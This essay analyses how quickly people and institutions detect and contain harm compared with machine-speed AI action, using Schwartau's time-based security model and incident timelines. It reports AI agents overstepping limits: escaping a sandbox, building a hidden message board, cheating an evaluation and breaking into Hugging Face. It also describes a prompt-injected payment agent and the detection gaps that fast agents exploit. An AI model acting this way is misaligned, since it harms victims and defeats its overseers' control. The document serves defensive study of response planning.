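# Human and institutional response times compared with machine-speed AI action

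## The claim that brief AI harm will be caught in time

Response time is the interval between the start of a harmful event and the moment someone stops it. Fire brigades, air forces, banks and computer security teams all plan around it. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems carry out long strings of actions, such as sending messages, moving money, and writing and running code, with no person reading or approving each step. These systems can work at machine speed, a pace set by computing and networks, while the people responsible for them still have to read alerts, make phone calls, wait for permission and sleep.

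The gap between the two speeds bears on a common reassurance. Much of the worry about AI concerns systems that work against people's interests for months or years. A brief action, or episode, is a smaller thing: a bounded run of AI activity, lasting seconds to a few days, that ends by itself or that somebody stops. The reassurance is that people would notice the damage from such an episode and reverse it before it grew. Some writers on AI risk lean on this and others dispute it. It sounds like one claim, but it has five premises:

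1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. Someone with authority decides to act.
3. Someone actually stops the harmful activity.
4. Someone undoes the damage.
5. All of this happens before the harm grows past repair.

As a general assurance, the claim requires all five premises to hold for every brief episode. A critic can refute it with one kind of episode for which one premise fails. If nobody would notice a certain sort of theft, the general claim that "we would catch it in time" is false, however good people are at deciding, stopping and repairing. This does not show that any given episode ends badly, since the harm may be small or the thief may lack the skill to succeed.

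The claim also requires all five premises to hold in the same episode. If each one holds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it held, all five hold in about 59 episodes out of 100. The nine-in-ten figure is made up, but the chance that every premise holds does fall quickly even when each one is likely. Whether 59 in 100 is tolerable depends on how much harm occurs in the other 41.

The premise that harm will be detected can hold while the premise that someone will respond in time fails. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes the hijacking of Ethiopian Airlines flight ET-702, bound from Addis Ababa to Rome early on February 17, 2014. The co-pilot told ground control that he had taken the plane and meant to fly it to Geneva, so nobody had to detect the hijacking. The Swiss Air Force provided no escort because it operated only on weekdays, starting at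 8 a.m. and stopping for lunch. The plane still landed safely in Geneva at 6:02, which shows that a premise can fail without the worst outcome following.

### An invented incident, by the clock

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the stages of a response. A wholesaler lets an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, pay its suppliers. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the agent processes an invoice in which a thief has hidden instructions, and follows them.

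| Clock | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent sends the bank a batch of false payments. The bank holds every batch for 30 minutes before it releases the money. | First harmful act |
| 02:04 | The agent copies the customer list, along with some company passwords, to the thief's server. | A further harmful act |
| 02:06 | The agent's run ends. | End of the brief action |
| 02:10 | A monitoring program raises an alarm. The night analyst reads it and confirms that it is genuine. | End of the detection lag |
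| 02:30 | The bank releases the first batch. The thief, who now has the passwords, keeps sending more. | The barrier gives way |
| 05:00 | The thief finishes emptying the accounts that received the first batch. | The reversal window for those payments closes |
| 06:00 | The finance director wakes up, sees the missed calls and orders a freeze. | End of the decision lag |
| 06:10 | The bank freezes the account and the company cancels the passwords. | Containment |
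| Sunday onward | The thief writes to customers in the company's name. Those who are taken in hand over their own contacts, and the thief writes to them as well. | Compounding harm |
| Nine days later | Staff finish correcting the accounts. | End of the repair |

The detection lag is the time from the first harmful act until someone responsible knows that something is wrong. Security reports on intrusions call it dwell time. In the wholesaler's case it was ten minutes, which is very good, but it was that short only because the analyst was at her desk. An alarm that nobody has read does not end the lag. If she had been asleep until seven, the alarm would still have gone off at 02:10, but the lag would have been five hours. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says in its guidance on protecting nuclear sites that detection begins when a sensor goes off and is complete only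 when someone has assessed the alarm and found it to be a sign of malicious activity. Computer incidents need this assessment too. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, notes that it often takes further analysis to tell whether a suspicious event is an incident at all.

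The decision lag is the time from an alert until a person or system with authority orders action. Here it is 3 hours 50 minutes, all spent waiting for someone to answer the phone. Containment means stopping the attacker or the system from doing further harm, not repairing harm already done, and it takes ten minutes once ordered. Response time is the sum of the detection lag, the decision lag and the containment time, which here is 4 hours 10 minutes.

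Incident records often combine containment and repair. The VERIS Community Database, a public collection of breach reports, has a field named "time to containment", but Farhang and Grossklags point out that it covers the time from the first compromise to containment *or restoration*. An entry of "three weeks" could mean that the intruder had access for three weeks, or that the victim removed the intruder in an hour and spent the rest of the time rebuilding servers. Nelson and colleagues separate the two as Respond and Recover, and the difference in how long they take has grown. When NIST published the previous edition of its guide in 2012, organisations usually finished both within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

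The reversal window is the period in which an act can still be undone. The wholesaler could have cancelled the first batch until 02:30, and could have asked the receiving banks to return the money until the thief moved it. Each act has its own window, so an episode may have dozens. Compounding harm is harm that keeps growing after the act that started it has ended. The letters to customers do this kind of harm, and neither the end of the agent's run nor the freeze at 06:10 stops it.

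### Three durations

Discussions of brief AI harm tend to confuse how long the AI acts, how long the response takes and how long the harm lasts. In this incident, the AI acted for six minutes and the company's response took 4 hours 10 minutes. The harm has no clear end. Staff finished with the accounts in nine days, but the money from the first batch never came back, and the letters to customers may continue for as long as they work.

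The length of an AI system's action does not determine how long or how serious its harm will be. An agent's run may last six minutes, but the harm can continue if the run leaves behind something that works without the agent, such as a copied password or a payment in transit. A long action can also do trivial harm, as when an AI system spends a month scrambling a test database that an engineer then restores from a backup within hours.

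Brevity helps with one of the five premises, because nobody has to stop the AI if an episode ends by itself. But the wholesaler needed someone to stop the thief, who carried on with the stolen passwords. Brevity doesn't help with the other four premises, and it probably makes noticing harder, because by 02:06 the analyst had no running activity left to catch.

### Schwartau's inequality

There is a simple test of whether a response comes fast enough, and it is older than the present worry about AI. It comes from Winn Schwartau (1999), in *Time Based Security*, a short book on computer security; he had already set out the model a year earlier in a journal article, *Time-based security explained* (1998). By his own account in Times Higher Education, he and a companion worked on the idea on bar napkins in Warsaw while their hosts ran five hours late. His complaint was that security people kept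 building higher walls with no means of measuring how good the walls were. Time, he thought, they could measure. A protection works if

P > D + R

where P is the time for which the protection holds, D is the time it takes to detect the attack and R is the time it takes to react. If the inequality fails, the attacker has free run of the place for a period called the exposure, which lasts D + R − P. All the clocks have to start together, at the beginning of the attack. In the terms used above, D is the detection lag, R is the decision lag plus the time for containment, and D + R is the response time.

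For the wholesaler, the barrier is the bank's hold, so P is 30 minutes. D is 10 minutes and R is 4 hours, so the exposure (D + R − P) is 3 hours 40 minutes, from 02:30 to 06:10.

A perfect alarm, one that reached the analyst at the instant of the first false payment, would have cut the exposure by only ten minutes. Standing authority to act, which is permission granted in advance for a person or a program to stop something without asking, would have helped more. With the same alarm and the same barrier, the analyst would have ordered the freeze at 02:10, it would have taken effect at 02:20, and the first batch would never have left the bank. Schwartau wanted management to agree beforehand that under condition A the administrator takes reaction B and only then phones the managers and the lawyers. He had seen companies come almost to a halt in the middle of an attack because they had no such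 policy.

People who guard buildings use the same rule. The US Defense Department's design criteria for electronic security systems, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), include a worked case in which an intruder needs slightly over eight and a half minutes to get through the barriers to the target. Guards who take five minutes to arrive get there in time, but guards who take eleven arrive after the intruder has reached the target.

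Schwartau was more pessimistic about computer networks. He argued that nobody can tell how long a firewall will hold, so a careful defender should set P to zero, which makes the exposure D + R. In his example of a jewellery shop, the plate glass window gives no protection, the alarm detects the hammer within a second, and the robbers allow themselves two minutes before the police might arrive, so the exposure is 121 seconds. For a network, he supposes a superb detector that spots any known attack in 10 seconds. Someone must then be told (2 minutes), get to a place where they can act (5 minutes) and fix the problem (2 minutes), for a total of 9 minutes 10 seconds. He admits that five minutes is generous, since people take lunch breaks and weekends off, and that notification alone takes as long as 64 hours in some cases. Using that figure instead of his two minutes raises the exposure to 64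 hours, 7 minutes and 10 seconds, so the speed of the detector makes little difference.

The test is only as reliable as its measurements, and R, the reaction time, is the hardest to define. In a later excerpt, *Measure Your Security*, Schwartau lets each organisation decide whether the reaction ends when the administrator gets the message, when someone has corrected the setting, or after the forensic work. A firm that stops timing at the message will report a short R even if the intruder is still inside. R has to include at least the time to containment if the test is to show whether people catch AI harm in time.

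P needs as much care. The IAEA warns that delay helps the response only if it comes after the first detection. Suppose the wholesaler's monitoring program had watched for money leaving the account instead of for odd batches going in. The alarm would then have come at 02:40, ten minutes after the release, and with the same four-hour reaction the freeze would have come at 06:40. The exposure would have been 4 hours 10 minutes, the same as with no hold, because the hold would have delayed the thief only before the alarm.

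P also depends on who is attacking. Farhang and Grossklags define it as the time the attacker needs to carry out the attack successfully, so a faster attacker shortens P even if the defences stay the same. Some barriers are unaffected by the attacker's speed, such as a bank's 30-minute hold on payments, which delays a person and a program equally. But a barrier that relies on tedious work is weaker against software, because file servers that take a human intruder a week to search will not delay a program for that long. An organisation that measured its P against human intruders may therefore have a much shorter P than it thinks.

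Even slow data thieves often finish before their victims notice. Farhang and Grossklags searched 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in the VERIS database, up to 2016, for exact times. They found 150 with an exact figure for how long the victim took to discover the incident, but only five with one for how long the thief took to get data out. Four cases, from 2011 to 2015, have both figures. The thief finished first in all four, taking 7 days when discovery took 10, 2 days when it took 15, two weeks when it took a month, and two months when it took a year. Four cases are very few, and Farhang and Grossklags offer the pattern only as a preliminary approximation.

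Exposure is a length of time, not an amount of damage. Schwartau used to ask his audiences how much harm an intruder could do with 9 minutes and 10 seconds of unlimited access, and he reports that they groaned. In their two minutes, the jewel robbers could take only what a few people can carry. The wholesaler's agent needed six minutes to send a batch of payments and a whole customer list, and a faster agent could have done more in that time. Two organisations with the same exposure can therefore face very different losses, and a defender who halves the exposure gains nothing if the attacker doubles its pace in the meantime.

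The inequality covers noticing, deciding and stopping, but not undoing. A defender who fails it may still get everything back if the reversal window is long, so the comparison has to be made separately for each act. The window for the wholesaler's first payments closed at 05:00, an hour before the order to freeze, and waking the director sooner might have saved some of the money. Schwartau concedes that his method does not apply in the same way to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data, and that a defender has to work out each one separately. Secrecy, for example, could not be restored once the thief had a copy of the customer list at 02:04, six minutes before the alarm.

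## How fast automated and AI-run attacks act

Schwartau's test requires measurements of attackers as well as defenders. The most quoted attack speeds come from three security firms that victims hire to investigate break-ins and remove intruders: CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks (whose investigators are called Unit 42) and Google's Mandiant. The firms start and stop their clocks at different moments, but the press often quotes their results as if they were interchangeable.

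### Intrusions that people run

Breakout time, the best-known measure, is the time between an intruder's first foothold and its move to a second machine. After breakout, defenders can no longer just isolate one computer and have to find out how far the intruder has spread. CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018, when the average was 1 hour 58 minutes. The average in the firm's 2026 report is 29 minutes and the fastest case took 27 seconds, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Under an older rule of thumb, defenders should detect a threat within 1 minute, investigate it within 10 and remove it within 60. A team that takes the full time allowed would now remove the average intruder at least half an hour after breakout.

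The average breakout time excludes intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine. The 27 seconds are the shortest time observed, and a firm that watched twice as many intrusions would probably report a shorter minimum even if attackers had not sped up. George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike, now says that breakout time no longer reflects reality because the gap between human and machine speed has almost closed, and the firm is discussing what should replace the measure.

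Palo Alto Networks measures the time to a later event, when data leaves the victim's network. Its *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which draws on more than 750 major incidents, found that in "the fastest cases we investigated" data theft came 72 minutes after first access, four times as fast as a year earlier. The earlier figure was 285 minutes, according to BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds*. That headline mistakes the time to data theft for the time to breach, and it omits that the figure covers only the fastest cases. A typical theft took longer.

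Palo Alto Networks credits AI with the acceleration, but its findings offer another explanation. More criminals now skip encrypting the victim's files and go straight to stealing them, which the firm itself describes as faster. This shortens the time to data theft whether or not they use AI, so comparing one year with the next cannot separate the two causes.

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into systems, then pass the access to another group that does the serious damage, such as encrypting files for ransom. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between first access and this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, not because the second group reacts that quickly. A defender who sees a minor infection may therefore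 have almost no time before a dangerous group has everything it needs.

Kutscher also puts the mean time to exploit at an estimated minus 7 days. Time to exploit is the number of days between a software maker releasing a patch for a flaw and attackers first using that flaw, so a negative value means the attack came before the patch. The mean alone cannot establish Kutscher's conclusion that such early attacks are now routine. It would also be minus 7 days if attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth flaw 97 days before it.

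Estimates differ with the interval measured. iXBT cites research in which the average time from a flaw's public disclosure to the first attempt to exploit it fell from 115 days in 2024 to 44 days in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), Microsoft's annual threat report gives a median of well under 24 hours from a flaw's discovery in the wild to a working exploit. These figures need not contradict one another, since patch, disclosure and discovery are different events, and extreme values affect a median less than a mean. All of these intervals have shortened. They measure how long defenders have to close a hole before someone uses it, not how long an attack lasts, and defenders commonly need weeks to install a patch.

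Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. The figures for that year therefore mostly reflect how fast human criminals work when they use good scripts and divide the labour, and they are a baseline for the speed of AI agents.

### Intrusions that AI agents run

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported the first AI-run espionage campaign and attributed it to Chinese attackers. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an article by an executive at the software company GitLab, reports that AI agents carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operations and that people stepped in fewer than seven times, at critical decision points. The article also repeats a rate of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic has since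 corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second, or perhaps a thousandth of the speed. Even several requests per second is ordinary for a program but faster than a person could sustain. The few human decisions probably affected the length of the campaign more than the request rate did, because the operation moved at human speed wherever the agents had to wait for a person.

In a faster intrusion on November 28, 2025, an attacker went from first access to full administrator rights over a company's Amazon cloud account in under ten minutes. Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* reports this from the findings of Sysdig, which sells cloud security. Sysdig inferred the use of AI from evidence such as the style of the code and a reference to a software repository that does not exist. The inference is reasonable, but it is unclear how much of the work a person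 did in those ten minutes. Amazon replied that the customer had misconfigured its storage and that Amazon's own systems had worked as designed, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*.

A year later, the role of AI was clearer. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a freely available framework in which AI agents run security-testing tools, to look for credentials developers had left in public code. In one case, an agent found a working credential, signed in and began extracting secrets from the victim's cloud service five minutes after it started searching. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) adds that a batch of the agent's requests failed, and corrected requests succeeded about 28 seconds later without human help.

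Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five minutes come from a single observed case, not an average of the incidents Microsoft analysed. They include the search, which did the victim no harm, so the victim had less than five minutes to respond after the first unauthorised sign-in. Schwartau's imaginary network defender, who needed 9 minutes 10 seconds, would have been more than four minutes late.

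Amazon has the most closely timed case because it owned the target. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that the company runs tens of thousands of decoys, fake servers that record what attackers do, and presented a year of results on December 3, 2026. One decoy offered a set of tools with no public documentation. An AI agent read the descriptions and within 348 milliseconds correctly used the tool that gave out fake credentials. It tested them within ten seconds and went on to complete 94 actions in 12 minutes 42 seconds.

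Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the agent's actions came less than half a second after the one before, and that the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the agent changed its strategy. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the agent was autonomous. It argues that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, and that a fixed script could have matched the pace but could not have used tools its programmer had never seen. The agent tried five ways of getting the data out, changing method after each failure, though the data were synthetic. The attack took 12 minutes 42 seconds, but nobody resisted it because the target was a decoy built to let attackers in.

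CrowdStrike found four previously undescribed groups that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in attacks between May and August 2026. iXBT reports that in a campaign against medical organisations in Argentina, one agent changed its approach 29 seconds after its first attempt was blocked, and had taken credentials from a central server 17 minutes after that. The attackers compromised at least 15 organisations and stole medical records from at least one.

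Microsoft, Amazon and CrowdStrike observed different attackers, but the agents took similar times to try something else after a failure, at 28 seconds, 30 to 68 seconds, and 29 seconds respectively. Three cases are few, and the firms probably did not define the pause in the same way. Still, the similarity suggests that an obstacle meant to make an intruder stop and think may delay an agent for only about half a minute, unless it also triggers something that shuts the agent out.

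### Fast steps, slower operations

CrowdStrike estimates that an AI agent can issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while a person usually manages a few dozen. The ratio is around fifty to one, but the whole attack speeds up by less because any attack on a system the attacker does not control involves some waiting. In a hypothetical ten-hour intrusion, a person spends six hours reading, thinking and typing and four waiting for scans to run and files to copy. An agent fifty times as fast at the six-hour part finishes it in about seven minutes. The whole intrusion still takes 4 hours 7 minutes, which is less than two and a half times as fast. Engineers call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law.

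The pace of an AI-run attack can vary widely, as a campaign against universities in East Asia shows. Amazon found the attackers' control server exposed on the internet and reconstructed the operation from its files. The operators had given AI agents lists of university addresses and simply told them to take control of the machines. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and could write files to the server about 11 minutes after they began mapping the program. Despite the article's title, full control of the server came only in a later session. A person then supplied a connection into the university's network and directed the agents to more machines.

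The same agents also took 148 actions over about 16 hours against one database without gaining control of it. They spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations on another server and did not get in. The whole campaign lasted about 48 hours, starting on September 8, 2026.

| Who was acting | Actions | Time | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, by CrowdStrike's estimate | A few dozen commands | 1 hour | 1 to 3 minutes |
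| An AI agent, by CrowdStrike's estimate | About 1,500 commands | 1 hour | 2.4 seconds |
| The agent in Amazon's decoy | 94 | 12.7 minutes | 8 seconds |
| The agents attacking the university database | 148 | About 16 hours | 6.5 minutes |

CrowdStrike counts commands and Amazon counts actions, which may be larger units, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the agents that attacked the database acted more slowly than CrowdStrike's human, probably because they spent time waiting and floundering. An agent has to wait for the target to respond, for its own tools to finish and for its AI provider to return the next instruction, and providers limit how much a customer can request. The designers of ARTEX evidently ran into such limits, because their framework switches to another provider or account when one reaches its limit, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*.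 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon's cloud division, has seen defenders' agents flounder. Given an impossible task, he told Computertrends, they sink deeper into the problem and then start trying absurd things.

The failures do little to protect the next victim, because agents can work on many targets in parallel and an attacker who has one success loses little from sixteen wasted hours elsewhere. The length of a campaign therefore doesn't show how long a particular victim has to respond. The administrators of the medical imaging server had 11 minutes before the attack reached the point of writing files, even though the campaign lasted 48 hours.

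Longer operations follow the same pattern. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes an ARTEX campaign that ran from October 3, 2026 until Amazon disrupted it on November 5. The agents stole access keys for AI services, checked that they worked and used them to run the AI requests needed to steal more. The campaign consisted of a great many brief actions, each against a victim who had to notice it alone.

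Some operations fall between these extremes and take hours. Help Net Security reports that an FBI alert about ARTEX described intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's investigators watched a criminal use an AI chatbot and a team of agents to plan a mass credential theft, write the software and carry out the attack in less than six hours. The criminal stole thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

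Attackers also find targets sooner than they did in 2024. Half of Amazon's new AI decoys received their first contact within 107 minutes in 2026, compared with 19.5 hours in 2024, and the quickest contact came after 87 seconds. Computertrends calls these events contacts and Clubic calls them attacks, but a first contact may be no more than a probe. Even so, a company that puts a new AI server online a day before securing it takes a bigger risk than it would have two years earlier.

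### The firms behind the figures

Most of these speeds come from companies that sell faster response. Palo Alto Networks, for example, follows its figures with advice to use AI to contain threats at machine speed. Its commercial interest does not make the 72-minute figure false, but it may help explain why the summary leads with the fastest cases and omits the typical one.

The samples are also biased because investigators see the incidents for which victims call them in. They seldom see an intrusion that a company's own staff stopped at the first alarm, or one that nobody has noticed. Slow intruders are presumably easier to stop before they reach a second machine or get any data out, so leaving out the ones defenders stopped makes attackers look faster than they are on average. No one has an average over all attempts, but it would probably be longer than 29 minutes.

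Individual AI cases become public because they are remarkable, and some of the evidence for them comes from the agents' own working records. An agent's note that it broke into a company does not prove that it did. Amazon separated the traffic it had observed from activity elsewhere that it could not confirm, a distinction that Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* notes with approval. Amazon also warned that the agents had not necessarily breached every target in their records.

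The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency and not a vendor, also reports that attacks have sped up. On November 24, 2026 it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), which announced a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's reasons for concern, which are that the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from their failures at once and cost little to run. The agency also says that they exploit no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. This suggests that speed matters most where defences were already poor. For example, an exposed key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

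The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, ran two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, against its hardest simulated company network. The network had stronger security controls than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh, a deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

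His caution points to the main weakness of fast agents, their conspicuous traffic. By default ARTEX does nothing to disguise its traffic, and Microsoft considers its machine-speed bursts the most reliable sign of it, @IT reports. In one campaign Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. The NCSC also finds current tools easy to detect, though it warns that later ones may prioritize stealth. Attackers who want stealth will have to give up some speed, because spreading out requests takes time. But even with conspicuous traffic, a five-minute run will often end before anybody reads the alarm.

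## How long it takes to notice

Before people notice an intrusion, something has to produce a signal, such as a log entry or an alarm. A person then has to see the signal, and someone has to understand what it means. For the wholesaler, all three steps happened at 02:10.

Weeks can pass between a system recording an attack and a person recognizing it. A log can hold a clear record of a theft for months without anybody opening it, and an analyst can read an alert, take it for a routine test and close it. Published detection times give only the total time from attack to recognition, so a figure of two weeks may describe a company with no alarms or one whose staff ignored an alarm on the first day. A better sensor would help only the company with no alarms.

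### Dwell time in 2025

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the firm's 2025 investigations, provides the best-known baseline. It puts the median dwell time at 14 days, up from 11 the year before, so half of the victims took two weeks or more to learn that someone was inside. That is 280 times as long as the 72 minutes it took for data to leave the network in the fastest cases that Palo Alto Networks investigated. The ratio exaggerates the ordinary gap because it compares a typical victim with an unusually fast thief. But even a thief who took a week would finish before the median victim noticed.

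The rise in median dwell time from 11 days to 14 is weak evidence that defenders got worse. Mandiant found only a marginal drop in the share of incidents that victims discovered within a week. It attributes the longer median largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups Mandiant saw in 2025, twice their share in 2024. Facing more of these patient attackers would lengthen the median even if defenders were just as skilled as before.

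Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of the investigations, an outside party told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers told them in 14 per cent. In ransomware attacks, where criminals encrypt the victim's files and demand money to unlock them, victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers in 44 per cent of cases and found it themselves in 41 per cent.

Ransomware attackers announce the attack because nobody pays a ransom without knowing about it. The encryption is hard to miss anyway, because the victim's computers stop working. People find such obvious harm quickly, but the ransom note shortens the detection lag only after the files are encrypted, when the victim can no longer prevent it.

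Quiet theft, by contrast, leaves the original files in place, breaks nothing and prompts no customer complaints. The victim has to find it from traces, which some intruders take care not to leave. Mandiant describes a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM, which intruders install on equipment that ordinary security software cannot monitor. Intrusions that involved it went undetected for an average of 393 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days, and one that did so would have lost the record of the original break-in about ten months before it discovered an intrusion of average length.

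Investigators' samples leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, which would lengthen this median, and intrusions that a company's own staff caught within the hour, which would shorten it.

The bigger difficulty is that these figures mostly describe intruders who stayed. A victim has four months to notice a spy who remains that long, but a program that copies a password file in five minutes and leaves can be detected only from the traces of those five minutes. How obvious an intrusion's effects are probably matters more than how long it lasts. People would notice a five-minute deletion of a company's files as soon as they tried to open them, but might not notice a five-minute copy for weeks.

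### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

No one publishes dwell times for intrusions by AI agents. The most closely documented case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person directed the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives the times of the main events to the minute, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so readers can measure how long each company took to notice and understand the attack.

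OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

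The test also contained tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck tended to look for the answer elsewhere, and 93 per cent of the tasks they later discussed with one another were among those 198.

#### Signals from May to July

The trouble began during earlier training, on May 12, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the package server asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and left their own, using the server as an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. The team had therefore seen the two main elements of the later attack more than six weeks before it happened.

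On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept their access for another eight days. Late on July 4 their activity overloaded the server and it went down. Responders investigated on July 5 and found unauthorised accounts and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They took it offline, rebuilt it, closed the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

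OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' messages, although responders had found the board on June 27. Those leaders were deciding what to repair, and they fixed a compromised server but not the agents' tendency to pool what they learned. OpenAI had trained the internal model during the weeks when the first board was in use.

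OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents reached the internet again at 12:06 a.m. on July 8. By that afternoon they had found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt server and had a new message board.

#### The intrusion

Over the next two days, agents took over a publicly reachable program belonging to an outside company's customer and used it as a base. They also found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack was an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on the test.

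The first confirmed theft from Hugging Face's own machines happened at 04:38 on Saturday, July 11, when a specially built dataset caused one of them to expose its internal settings, including credentials. The credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face machine. The agents went from that kind of access on a single machine to administrator access across several clusters, the groups of machines that run the company's services, in under 13 hours.

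Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. The agents were busiest on Saturday, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The last recovered action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access.

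Hugging Face had signals throughout the attack. noze, an Italian company summarising the technical timeline, writes that several layers of the security system produced alerts, but that these never received the priority they deserved and so were not connected while the attack was running. The last part cannot be quite right, since the security team cut the network before the agents had finished. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an automated alert-sorting system and reports that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. The two accounts are largely consistent if the signals were correlated late in the attack.

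Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16 that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, July 13, detection came between 43 and 58 hours after the first theft. The company also said it had made an improvement so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This implies that paging did not work that reliably on the weekend of the attack.

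#### Two investigations of one incident

Hugging Face knew by July 16 that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, but not which model the agents used or who was running them. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data.

At 12:03 on Sunday, July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert that agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems. The agents were partly using key material and code left over from the earlier activity. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from an internal store. Nobody yet had reason to connect these events with Hugging Face.

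On July 20, OpenAI learned almost by accident that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already cancelled two of them during its own response. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the story in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also come across the address of OpenAI's package server in its investigation.

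OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. It reported shutting down all work with that family of internal models by July 23, and stopped all training and use of the model at issue on July 25. It then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on July 29.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see the message board in use (about May 26) | First theft from Hugging Face (July 11, 04:38) | About 6½ weeks |
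| Staff trace an alert to the evaluation (June 27) | First theft from Hugging Face | 2 weeks |
| First theft from Hugging Face | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts access (July 13, 14:14) | 2 days 10 hours |
| First theft from Hugging Face | OpenAI's alert (July 19, 12:03) | 8 days 7 hours |
| First theft from Hugging Face | OpenAI links the theft to its agents (July 20) | About 9 days |
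| OpenAI's alert | OpenAI shuts down the last version it found (July 29) | 10 days |

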